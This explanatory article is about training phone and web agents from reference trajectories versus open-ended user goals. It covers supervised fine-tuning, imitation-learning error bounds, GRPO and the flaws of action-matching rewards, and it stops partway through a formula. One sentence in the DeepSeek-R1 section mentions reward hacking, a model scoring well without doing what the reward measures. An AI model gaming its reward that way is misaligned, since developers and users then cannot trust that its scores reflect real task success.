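# Training AI agents on fixed reference trajectories or for open-ended user goals

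## What are golden action trajectories and open-ended user goals?

An agent is a language model or a vision-language model (which also takes in images) that operates software one step at a time, by clicking, typing, calling tools or messaging the user. Developers build agents for phones, web browsers and desktop computers, and many of these agents work through the graphical user interface (GUI), the same buttons and menus that people use. A common way to train an agent is to record a person doing a task and teach the model to reproduce the recorded actions. Researchers call the recording a golden action trajectory or reference trajectory.

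A golden action trajectory suits an instruction such as "pause the stopwatch". "Order dinner for Friday" is harder, because many orders would carry it out and the best one depends on things the user never typed. An instruction like that expresses an open-ended user goal.

### The agent's loop

Suppose a user gives the dinner instruction to an agent on a phone, and the delivery app opens on a screen with a search bar, a list of favourites and a map of restaurants. The agent receives the instruction and an observation of the screen, then outputs one action, such as a tap on the search bar. The screen changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a record of its earlier steps. This repeats until the agent outputs an action that ends the task.

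Observations are mainly either text descriptions of the interface, such as a web page's HTML, or screenshots (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents*). The text often contains much irrelevant styling detail, and on some platforms it is incomplete or missing, so researchers increasingly use screenshots. The list of possible actions is usually short. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an open-source framework for desktop agents, uses about a dozen kinds, including clicking at a pair of coordinates, scrolling, typing text, waiting, and terminating with "success" or "failure".

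In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the agent's behaviour as a policy, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t)$, which gives the probability of each action $a_t$ at step $t$. The probability depends on the state of the environment $s_t$ and the agent's internal state $h_t$, which holds the history and anything the agent has retrieved or worked out. The agent receives the instruction with the first state. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions.

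### What a reference trajectory records

For the dinner task, an annotator might tap the search bar, type "noodles", open the first restaurant, add a dish, pick Friday at seven and confirm. The dataset then contains the instruction and a series of screens, each paired with the action the annotator took. It does not include why the annotator chose noodles, or that the favourites list would also have worked.

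In *Android in the Wild*, Rawles, Li and colleagues (2023) collected one of the largest such datasets. They gave paid raters randomly chosen instructions to carry out on emulated Android phones, and told them to imagine that a friend had asked for the task. Raters finished by marking the task complete or impossible. Wang and colleagues instead recorded people on their own computers, capturing screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, a structured description of what is on the screen. One task can produce thousands of low-level events, so their software merges them into compact actions. It then pairs each click with a frame from before the mouse began to move, since a later frame could show the cursor already on the right button and reveal where to click. Their dataset has 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each.

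Newer collections rely more on video. *CUA-Suite* (2026) contains about 10,000 demonstrated tasks in 87 applications, with roughly 55 hours of continuous recording. In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) turned internet videos into more than 53,000 trajectories without recording new demonstrations, using a model that infers a user's action from consecutive screens.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had annotators label one golden trajectory for each of the 1,080 tasks in *MobileBench-OL*, a benchmark set in Chinese phone apps, after cutting out loading screens, advertisements and permission requests. They point out that a task may have several valid trajectories and that the golden one is not always the shortest. For example, the customer service page of the video app Bilibili is four steps away through the Help Center, but most people do not realise this and may take seven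 steps through Settings. Wang and colleagues dropped the requirement for flawless recordings, because an agent trained only on perfect runs gets little practice at detecting and repairing mistakes.

Some datasets also hold many recordings of the same task. *Android in the Wild* has 715,142 episodes for 30,378 instructions, and Rawles and colleagues varied the starting screens to get different paths. The part covering Google's apps has about 2,000 episodes per instruction, but the web shopping part has only about two, so a shopping task comes close to having a single recorded path.

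### How models learn from recordings and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to give high probability to recorded outputs. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the recorded output, $D$ is the dataset and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. For an agent, $x$ is the instruction, screen and history, and $y$ is the annotator's next action. Applied to actions in this way, SFT also goes by the name behaviour cloning. The recorded output can include more than the action. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on bare pairs of screens and actions, their agent completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. They got much better results after using another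 model to write out reasoning for each step, which the agent then learned to produce before acting.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own output, a reward function $r(x,y)$ scores it, and training raises the expected score. The developer decides what the reward measures, which could be similarity to a reference trajectory or whether a dinner order exists at the end, whatever route the agent took. Jiang and colleagues also show that SFT is mathematically a special case of RL in which every output earns zero unless it exactly matches the recorded one. If the annotator used the search bar, for example, a tap on the favourites list earns zero, the same as a tap on a blank part of the screen.

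Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is an RL method that compares several attempts at the same prompt. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, sampled 16 outputs per question and gave each one an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts at the dinner order succeed and success earns 1, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 succeed, or none do, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Learn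 and How Far to Roll Out*, describe GRPO over whole trajectories as a common approach for GUI agents. They add that a single score for a whole task is coarse because it doesn't identify which step needs to improve.

### SmartAgent's complaint

The AAAI 2026 paper *SmartAgent*, by Zhang, Gao and colleagues, objects to relying on golden trajectories. It grants that fixed paths get tasks done, but argues that they "tend to train embodied agents as rigid, task-oriented problem solvers" ("embodied" here means the agent acts in an environment, such as a phone). It also argues that a user's choice among several valid paths can reveal a preference, which training on one path discards.

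Their example is a user who asks for music recommendations. There is no single correct way to reach a collection of songs. Someone who types "Justin" and picks recently played songs probably wants Justin Bieber, and another route would suggest another taste. An agent could operate the music app perfectly and still learn none of this. Zhang and colleagues put the contrast as two conditional sets of actions, the first for existing agents and the second for the kind they propose:

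$$\{\text{Action}_i \mid \text{Task goal}\} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \{\text{Action}_i \mid \text{Task goal}, \text{User preference}\}.$$

The notation is loose, but Xu and colleagues state the same idea more precisely by adding a representation of the user's preferences, $p_u$, to the policy, which becomes $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t, p_u)$. The agent can then act differently for two people who type the same words on the same screen. Without $p_u$ or some equivalent in the history, both would get the same distribution over actions.

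The claim that fixed paths produce rigid problem solvers is more of a premise than a finding, because the *SmartAgent* experiments do not compare a model trained on one path with the same model trained on several. In an earlier version, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) wrote that fixed paths "can only train" such problem solvers. The later wording, "tend to", is easier to defend, given that *Android in the Wild*, one of the two datasets they cite as golden trajectories, has thousands of recordings for some instructions.

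There is some direct evidence that paths carry information about people. In *FingerTip 20K*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 21,437 episodes of everyday tasks that 95 people recorded on their own phones. They took one episode from each of 40 task categories and compared its action sequence with those of similar tasks, using a measure based on how many edits turn one sequence into the other. Sequences from the same person or the same age group were more alike than sequences from different age groups.

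That is a small sample, and the same person also has the same phone and apps, which could explain part of the likeness. A deeper problem is that a habit is not necessarily a preference. Someone who always opens the map may not care if the agent uses the search bar.

### Ordering dinner for Friday

Whether the user would care is what separates two situations that look identical on the screen.

Suppose the user has already told the agent that Friday's dinner is the green curry from one particular restaurant. The agent can find the restaurant through the search bar, the favourites list or the map, and all three routes end in the same order. If the annotator used the search bar and the agent uses the map, the agent has made no mistake, and its developers can learn nothing about the user from the difference. Training therefore needs a way to credit valid alternatives. Wu and colleagues do this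 in their benchmark by counting the customer service task as done whether the agent taps "Customer Service" or "Help Center".

Now suppose the user types only "order dinner for Friday". The agent could search for the lowest price, choose the nearest restaurant, or reorder a spicy Sichuan dish from the favourites list. All three provide dinner on Friday, but which one the user wants depends on whether they are short of money, plan to collect the food on foot, or love chilli. Crediting all three equally would teach the agent that the choice does not matter, when it does to this user. The agent has to learn something about the user, from past behaviour or by asking.

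Sometimes the steps an agent takes matter even when they lead to the same dinner. For example, the map may require the user's location, which the user might not want to share.

An implicit preference is a wish that bears on the task but is missing from the instruction. Xu and colleagues contrast implicit preferences, which an agent has to infer from behaviour or context, with explicit ones, which users specify directly. On their account of personalisation, the same task can properly end in different outcomes for different users. *PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that people naturally omit whatever recurs because they assume the agent can infer it from their history. It distinguishes complete instructions, vague instructions that omit a preference, and routines, where a good assistant would offer help before the user asks.

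However, a user's history doesn't always supply what a request leaves out. In two months of phone records from 91 users, Lyu and colleagues annotated 775 interactions that reflected a recurring preference and 215 that reflected a routine. For most users, one-off intentions outnumbered both. An agent that assumes every dinner order reflects a stable preference will often be wrong.

### Two training objectives, one agent

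"Task-oriented" and "user-oriented" are better read as names for training objectives than for kinds of agent. The first objective is to complete the task, and the second is to suit the person who asked for it. A developer can train one agent for both. *PSPA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personalised smartphone agents, includes both in its problem definition. The agent must reach a state that satisfies the current instruction, and it must also use its accumulated experience with the user to do better on later instructions. SmartAgent itself trains a single model first to operate the app and then to recommend items.

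Developers of language models already combine objectives in this way. In the last RL stage for DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues added together rewards for correct reasoning, for general helpfulness and safety, and for staying in one language. Scores on two tests of user preference rose by 25% and 17%, while mathematics and coding improved slightly. In a separate test, the language reward slightly reduced performance. The team used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

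## Why does copying one reference path make an agent rigid?

The SFT loss can be solved by hand, and the solution explains much, but not all, of the rigidity.

### What the loss rewards

For one recorded trajectory of $T$ steps, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, h_t),$$

where $a_t$ is now the annotator's action. Each term is zero when the agent gives the recorded action a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

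Suppose the annotator ordered dinner through the search bar. An agent that splits its probability evenly between the search bar and the favourites list has a loss of 0.69 on that step. Putting 90% on the search bar cuts the loss to 0.11. The loss reaches zero only if the agent gives the favourites list no probability.

SFT penalises good alternatives more than silly ones. If we treat each action as a single choice, a training step lowers the score of every unrecorded action in proportion to its current probability. For example, a pretrained model might give the favourites list a 30% probability and a blank patch of screen 1%. SFT would then lower the score of the favourites list thirty times as much.

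Now suppose many annotators did the task, and a share $q(a)$ of them took action $a$ on this screen. The average loss there is

$$-\sum_a q(a)\log \pi(a) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi).$$

The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the data. The second term measures how far the agent's probabilities are from the annotators' frequencies, and it is zero only when the two are equal. If 60% of annotators used the search bar and 40% used the map, the best fit is 60/40. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, with enough recordings and a model able to represent the annotators' behaviour, SFT also recovers their distribution over complete runs.

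So the loss keeps both routes, but the agent can still lose one of them when it acts. Many developers have the agent take its most likely action at every step, so with a 60/40 split it uses the search bar every time. Sampling from the probabilities would preserve the split. Sampling at a lower temperature falls in between because it makes the likelier action even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, 60/40 becomes about 69/31.

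A real network uses the same parameters for every screen instead of storing a separate table for each. If other recordings open the favourites list on similar screens, the network will still give that action some probability in the dinner task. Training moves the agent toward the extreme solution, and how close it gets depends on how long it trains and what else is in the dataset.

### Small errors over long tasks

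Knowing only one route is a bigger problem because the agent often can't stay on it. An agent that picks the right action 95% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, completes a 20-step task with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. It would need about 99.5% accuracy per step to finish 90% of such tasks.

Even that sum is optimistic, because it assumes accuracy stays at 95%. Developers measure accuracy on the annotator's screens, and after one wrong tap the agent may face a screen that no annotator visited. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors can compound in this way, with a cost that grows as the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the bound as

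$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

$J$ is the expected total cost when each step costs between 0 and 1, $\pi^*$ is the expert, and $\epsilon$ is the agent's error rate on the expert's own states. One factor of $T$ counts the steps at which the agent might first go wrong, and the other counts the later steps at which it might keep making mistakes. For a 20-step task with a 1% error rate, the bound allows 4 extra mistakes, compared with 0.2 if no mistake led to others. Mistakes do compound this much on some tasks, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions.

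One remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developer trains an agent on expert runs, lets it act, and asks the expert for the right action in every state it reached. The developer then adds these labels to the dataset, trains a new agent on all of it, and repeats the process. With DAgger, the agent's cost above the expert's grows roughly as $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the agent opens the wrong restaurant, $u$ is small because it can go back with one tap. But $u$ may be as large as the cost of the rest of the task once the agent has paid for the wrong meal, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than the one for training on expert runs alone.

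DAgger adds screens to the data, but the expert still labels each one with a single action. If the agent wanders onto the map, the expert could teach it a valid alternative by labeling the next step as choosing a restaurant there. But if the expert labels the next step as going back to the search bar, the agent learns to abandon that alternative.

Developers of GUI agents now use related methods that need no human at each step. *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* (2026) trains an agent on its own runs, using guidance from another model, Kimi K3, to produce better targets. The agent completed 67.2% of tasks on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of working Android apps, compared with 50.9% for the SFT baseline. Some of that gain may come from Kimi K3's guidance rather than from training on the agent's own runs.

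Later theory is kinder to plain copying. The quadratic bound assumes that we know only the agent's error rate per step. Foster and colleagues instead analyse the logarithmic loss that SFT uses, and prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $J$ is expected reward rather than cost, $\hat\pi$ is the trained agent, $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent, and $R$ is the range of the total reward. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, then $R=1$ and the length of the task no longer appears. The proof is based on whether the agent and the expert ever disagree during a run. They visit the same screens until they first disagree, so it makes no difference whether we check for disagreement on the agent's screens or the expert's, and the extra factor of $T$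 does not appear.

The result requires that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, that the model shares its parameters across steps, and that the set of policies includes the expert's. Under these conditions DAgger has no general advantage. Language models share their parameters this way, but the other two conditions are doubtful for phone agents. An annotator might skip the noodle restaurant because of a bad meal there last week, and no fixed rule from screens to actions can reproduce that. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies models that can't represent the expert exactly. It finds that the growth in error can be avoided in principle, but that there is a limit to how much any efficient algorithm can achieve.

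Foster and colleagues also analyze experts who vary their choices, as happens when several routes are recorded. In the worst case, the error shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so the agent needs many more recordings. The size of this penalty depends on how much the expected reward differs between the expert's choices. In theory, if the search bar and the map lead to the same dinner equally reliably, there is no difference in reward and the penalty almost disappears. It is harder to learn from annotators who order different dinners, some of which suit the user better than others.

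### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

If copying makes an agent rigid, an agent that learns from rewards should cope better with unfamiliar tasks. This is the idea behind the popular slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) traces the slogan to experiments with a card game and navigation tasks, where performance outside the training conditions fell steadily under SFT.

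For an agent, "outside the training conditions" can mean a new instance of a familiar task, a new type of task or a new app. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) uses a version of AndroidWorld that tests these separately, which is sensible because success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in one of five text environments and then tested them in all five. Gains carried over well within an environment but poorly between environments. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on easy tasks in WebShop, a simulated shopping site, improved from 17.4 to 77.5 on the hard ones. Averaged over that model's five training runs, scores rose by about 41 points in the training environment and by 3.4 points in the others. Training in a grid world called BabyAI cut its WebShop score from 28.6 to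 10.3. Training on a mixture of environments gave better all-round results. The experiment didn't include SFT, so it can't rank the two methods, but it shows that training with rewards can also produce a narrowly specialized agent.

Training on recordings alone greatly improves phone agents. *MobileRL* (2025) applies two rounds of SFT before any RL and measures success on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. Training on actions without written reasoning raised one base model's success rate from about 28% to 50.2%, and adding reasoning raised it to 56.8%. Another base model's rate rose from about 8% to 48.1%, then to 66.2%.

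The closest test of the golden-path idea comes from mathematics. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same math problems with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with reinforcement learning (RL), then tested them on other kinds of reasoning. RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on those other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem matched RL on mathematics but did worse on the other tasks.

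That comparison was uneven, because RL had used eight attempts per problem and SFT had used one. When Hou and colleagues ran SFT on as many correct solutions as RL had found, about 39,000, most of the gap closed. When they added about 98,000 incorrect attempts to match RL's total, SFT did about as well as RL. SFT did better than RL when they used a dataset of the same size with 90% of its solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B.

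They attribute the result to the variety of methods in the data. Another model labelled the methods in the solutions and found 138, most of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often and solved more questions with them. This explanation is plausible, though the number of examples rose along with the number of methods. The result shows that the SFT loss can pass on broad behaviour once something has produced the examples. It isn't an argument for doing without RL, since most of the winning data came from a model already trained with RL.

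Other work reaches similar conclusions by different means. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that plain SFT can match or exceed RL with the right data, and *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) finds that generalisation depends jointly on the data, the optimisation and the model's ability. It also cites a warning against variety for its own sake, because solutions with many branches can teach a model to explore inefficiently, while more direct ones transfer better.

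### Better recordings for the same loss

It is therefore worth keeping the loss and changing the demonstrations the agent copies. The obvious change is to record several demonstrations of each task. This stops the best fit from putting all its probability on one action, and Hou and colleagues' results suggest that it also helps on new tasks. But if ten annotators all succeed on the first try, their demonstrations add routes without adding examples of how to recover from a mistake.

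Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) designed *Trajectory2Gym* to fill that gap for agents that call software tools. In their pool of 34,772 candidate trajectories, only 10% contained a usable decision after a real error, so they generate tasks that require rarely recorded sequences. For example, an agent looks up a customer by email, gets "user not found", asks for a name and ZIP code, and tries again. They keep the failed lookup in the agent's context because it explains the recovery, but leave it out of the loss. They also leave out actions that rely on information the agent couldn't have had, such as an order number that appeared only in the data generator's private notes.

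SFT alone improved five Qwen3 models by 17 to 30 points on the mean of three tool-use benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 25% to 74% on Tau2, a customer service benchmark with simulated users. MUA-RL-32B, a larger agent trained with RL, scored 45%. The two models were trained on different data, so this is a good result for SFT but not a fair comparison with RL.

The ablations support variety less strongly than the headline result does. Selecting trajectories to cover more kinds of sequence, instead of at random, added 2.3 points. Each arm ran only once, and a single task can move the mean by more than half a point. Giving every interaction equal weight in the loss, however many training examples it yields, added 8.0 points. Increasing the target number of examples per sequence from two to four lowered the mean from 72.3 to 69.4.

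Hu and colleagues also found that training on careful recoveries can make agents rigid in a new way. Four of the five models got worse, by 6 to 13 points, on simple requests that need one immediate call. The researchers suspect that the agents had learned to gather information first, whether or not the request needed it.

Failed runs are another source of recovery steps. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 as the expert on WebShop, where it succeeded on only about 35% of the training tasks. Researchers usually discard the failures, which leaves a dataset of mostly easy purchases. An agent trained on this data learned to buy something from the first page of results even when everything on it was too expensive. GPT-4 had often pressed "Next" in those situations and then failed for some other reason, so discarding the failed runs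 also removed that useful step.

To recover such steps, they start the agent from several points along each failed run. If the agent fails from the beginning but succeeds from a later point, the expert's actions up to that point were probably useful. If the agent succeeds from one point but fails from the next, the expert probably made a mistake in between, and the agent should learn any later steps that lead back to success.

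On the larger WebShop dataset, the agent succeeded on 46.4% of tasks after SFT on successful runs but only 37.2% after SFT on all runs, so copying whole failed runs hurts performance. Repeated rounds of training on the agent's own successes raised the success rate to 53.6%. Adding the rescued steps raised it to 58.4%, and adding further runs from the weaker GPT-3.5 raised it to 62.0%. The method needs an environment that can restart from any point, which is easy in a simulated shop and usually impossible in a live account.

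A failed run may also be a good demonstration of a different task. *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on such runs using hindsight relabelling. In ALFWorld, a text-based household, an agent told to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet instead put a mug on the fridge. A larger model then lists every goal the agent achieved and marks which actions contributed. The agent trains on the run as a correct answer to "put a mug on a fridge", with the irrelevant actions excluded from the loss.

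The method raised success in unfamiliar rooms from 78.4% with SFT to 97.8%. With 800 ground-truth demonstrations, it reached 83.6%, better than plain SFT with more than 3,200. On WebShop, where each run can achieve only one goal, the score rose by 3 points. Relabelling only the final goals of failed runs gave 70.2% in ALFWorld, worse than not relabelling, so much of the benefit came from goals the agent had met along the way. Li and colleagues checked 200 labels by hand and found 90% correct. The method produces more training data for goals that are easy to achieve by accident. "Examine" tasks made up less than 5% of the relabelled data, and the agent trained on 800 demonstrations completed only about 55% of such tasks.

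*AgentBrew*, by Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), applies the same idea to GitHub, Notion and PostgreSQL, with no automatic check of success during training. A model infers what each run accomplished, and the method weights each action by how much it and its result raise the probability of the inferred instruction. Average task completion rose from 9.5% to 18.2%, compared with 10.3% for plain SFT and 12.3% for SFT on runs that a model had judged successful. On Notion, replacing the original instructions with inferred ones raised completion from 7.1% to 14.2%, which is roughly two more tasks, since scores there move in steps of about 3.6 points.

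Relabelling makes an agent less dependent on a single path because the same screen now appears with different goals and different correct actions. For example, tapping the favourites list is correct when the goal is "reorder a favourite". Relabelling doesn't help with an instruction that leaves the goal open, such as "order dinner for Friday". If the agent responds by accidentally ordering a Sichuan dish, the new label will be a request for Sichuan food, even if the user can't tolerate chilli.

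### Loss, data and decoding

The loss contributes to rigidity because it gives no credit to an unrecorded action, however good. But agents trained with the same loss can learn several routes when the recordings contain them, and Hu and colleagues' agents learned to recover from errors once they had examples of recovery to copy. For an agent with one clean recording per task, most of the rigidity therefore comes from the data. When the recordings do vary, decoding adds to the rigidity by always selecting the most common action.

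A developer can find the cause of the rigidity by sampling the agent's next action a few hundred times on a screen where several routes are valid. If the agent chooses the map in 40% of samples but never in ordinary use, the decoding method is excluding it. If the agent never chooses the map in the samples and no annotator used it, the agent needs better data or a different training signal. If the agent never chooses it even though annotators did, the model has fitted its data badly.

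Sampling actions instead of always choosing the most likely one would not help the agent adapt to individual users. Suppose 60 users in 100 want the search bar and 40 want the map. An agent that always uses the search bar suits 60% of them. One that samples 60/40 regardless of the user suits only 52% on average, since $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. To do better than 60%, the agent needs information about which user it is serving.

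## What happens when correct actions that differ from the reference are scored as errors?

Developers often score agents by action matching, which counts an action as correct only if it is the same as the reference action at that step. Even an agent that has learned several routes can therefore lose marks for taking one that differs from the reference. If the annotator tapped the search bar, the agent gets no point for opening the favourites list, even if that would also work.

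Developers compare an agent's actions with a reference both to test agents and to reward them during reinforcement learning. Scoring correct alternatives as errors makes a good agent look worse than it is in a test, and when the score is used as a reward, it also changes what the agent does.

### Matching as a test

Two taps a few pixels apart can press the same button, so every matching test needs rules for what counts as equal. *Android in the Wild* treated two taps as equal if they were within 14% of the screen from each other, or if both fell inside the same detected element after its box was enlarged to 240% of its original size. Two scrolls were equal if they ran along the same axis. The partial score was the share of steps that matched, and a run earned the complete score only if every step matched.

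In a test based on a reference trajectory, the agent is shown recorded screens one at a time instead of operating a phone. Whatever action it chooses, the next screen is the one the annotator reached. If the agent opens the map and the annotator didn't, the agent can't continue from there to show that the map would also have completed the task.

Scoring valid alternatives as errors lowers the complete score more than the partial score, because the complete score requires every step to match the recording. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes, and so would finish every task in real use, but has a 10% chance of taking a valid alternative at each step. On a ten-step task, its partial score would average 90%, but it would match the whole recording only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the time.

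Rawles and colleagues noticed this gap in 2023, when they had people judge one of their agents on tasks in Google's apps. The judges typically passed more runs than complete matching did. For example, Android's own back button and an app's back arrow do much the same thing, but they are far apart on the screen, so matching treats them as different actions. The researchers checked only about 87 runs from each of four test sets. They still considered matching a reasonable approximation of true success, and much cheaper than having someone watch every run.

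The complete score is described as a lower bound on true success. That is roughly right, but matching can also count a wrong action as correct. For example, the scroll rule treats scrolling up as a match for scrolling down.

### When a zero does not mean "wrong"

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, put the problem in mathematical terms. Their work is a training recipe for phone and web agents that learn from existing recordings. Let $\mathcal{A}^*(s)$ be the set of all actions that correctly advance the task from state $s$, and let $\tilde a(s)$ be the one the annotator took. Matching gives the reward

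$$\tilde r(s,a) = \mathbf{1}\{a = \tilde a(s)\},$$

which is 1 if the agent's action equals the annotator's and 0 otherwise. They call this reward partially verifiable when a 1 guarantees that the action is valid but a 0 does not show that it is invalid. Nothing in the recording shows which zeros are real errors.

They then ask how much a matching score reveals about success in live use, and prove that

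$$J(\pi) \ge 1 - H \cdot C(\pi) \cdot \bigl(1 - M(\pi) - \eta(\pi)\bigr).$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $J(\pi)$ is the probability that an agent with policy $\pi$ completes the task when it operates the software itself.
- $H$ is the maximum number of steps.
- $M(\pi)$ is the matching score, meaning the average probability that the agent gives to the reference action on the recorded screens.
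- $\eta(\pi)$ is the average probability that it gives to valid alternatives on those screens. Matching cannot measure this.
- $C(\pi)$ measures how far the agent strays from the data. For each state and each step, divide the probability that the agent is in that state by the state's share of the dataset. $C$ is the largest of these ratios.

This follows because $M + \eta$ is the chance of a valid action on a recorded screen, so the bracket is the chance of an invalid one. Multiplying by $C$ gives an upper bound on that chance for the screens the agent reaches, and multiplying by $H$ adds up the risk over all the steps.

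Suppose two agents have the same matching score, $M = 0.80$, with $H = 10$ and $C = 1$. The first puts another 15% of its probability on valid alternatives, so it makes errors 5% of the time, and the bound guarantees success on at least $1 - 10 \times 0.05$, or 50%, of tasks. The second never takes a valid alternative, so it makes errors 20% of the time, and the bound is $1 - 10 \times 0.20 = -1$, which guarantees nothing. If errors at different steps were independent, the second agent would still finish about 11% of tasks, and the first about 60%.

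The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The reference action is always valid.
- A run fails only if the agent takes at least one invalid action. This rules out crashes, and also agents that run out of steps on a valid but slow route.
- The agent never reaches a state that is missing from the dataset.

The last assumption can fail for the agents the theorem is about. If no annotator opened the map, an agent that opens it reaches a screen outside the dataset, and the bound no longer applies. The theorem therefore covers valid alternatives only when they lead to screens that appear in some recording.

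Setting $C$ to 1 is also optimistic. If each step of a ten-step task has its own screens, the opening screen makes up a tenth of the data, but the agent is certain to be on it at the first step. Even a perfect copy of the annotator then has $C = 10$, and the bound guarantees nothing for either agent in the example. The bound is more useful for showing what matching leaves out than for predicting a success rate.

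Yang and colleagues give an example in which the matching score ranks the worse agent higher. One agent takes the reference action 20% of the time, a valid alternative 70% of the time and a wrong action 10% of the time. A second agent does these 40%, 10% and 50% of the time. The second agent's matching score is twice as high, but it succeeds only 50% of the time, while the first succeeds 90% of the time.

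### What matching does as a reward

In reinforcement learning, those unreliable zeros become instructions to change. Suppose an agent in training with GRPO samples eight actions on the delivery app's opening screen. Two tap the search bar, as the annotator did. Three are valid alternatives, such as opening the map, and three are errors. GRPO turns their rewards into these advantages:

| Sampled actions | Matching reward | Advantage | Reward for any valid action | Advantage |
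|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 reference actions | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +0.77 |
| 3 valid alternatives | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.77 |
| 3 errors | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.29 |

With the matching reward, training discourages opening the map just as strongly as tapping a blank patch of screen. It also discourages the real errors less than half as strongly as it would if every valid action earned credit. This is because matching counts six failures out of eight instead of three, so a failing score is closer to the average.

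Matching can also train an agent to abandon a correct route it already follows reliably. If all eight samples open the map, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. But if one sample taps the search bar, as the reference does, that tap gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven correct map actions get −0.38 each.

In practice, Yang and colleagues use a reward a little looser than exact equality. A tenth of it depends on whether the output has the right format. The rest requires the right type of action, a tap inside the box around the annotator's target, and typed text whose word overlap with the annotator's exceeds a threshold. The advantages in the table stay the same as long as all eight outputs have the right format. However, the text rule can also give a 1 to the wrong text. For example, "Dinner for Saturday" passes because it shares two of its three words with "dinner for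 Friday".

### A penalty for drifting and weaker negative updates

Yang and colleagues keep the matching reward and try to limit the damage in two ways.

One is a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, a frozen copy of the model saved after fine-tuning on recorded actions. The penalty, subtracted during RL, is a small multiple of the KL divergence between the current agent's action probabilities and the frozen copy's. (The analysis of the SFT loss used the same measure.) Many recent RL recipes omit this penalty.

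They prove that the penalty can limit both of the quantities that matching cannot see. If the divergence on every screen is at most $\varepsilon$, then $C$ can grow only so far beyond its starting value. If the frozen copy also gives the reference action a probability of at least $1-\delta$, then

$$\eta(\pi) \le \delta + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, for example, the agent can put at most 20% of its probability on valid alternatives.

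That is an upper limit on good behaviour. A larger $\eta$ helps the agent in the bound on success. The penalty gives no credit to the map, and it makes the matching score more informative partly by keeping the agent near the demonstrated path, where there are fewer valid alternatives that could be scored as errors.

The penalty also helps preserve the variety of actions in the starting policy. Without it, the agent's action probabilities became much more concentrated during training. Yang and colleagues compared versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on AndroidControl, a dataset of recorded phone tasks. With no penalty, the agent matched the reference on 49.8% of steps in one attempt and on 58.0% in at least one of four attempts. With a strong penalty, the one-attempt figure was the same, but the four-attempt figure rose to 66.1%. The agent was sampling a wider range of actions, though the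 test could count only those that matched the reference.

Their other remedy is to weaken the negative updates. They multiply every negative advantage by

$$\lambda = \min(\lambda_0 + \kappa \hat p,\ 1),$$

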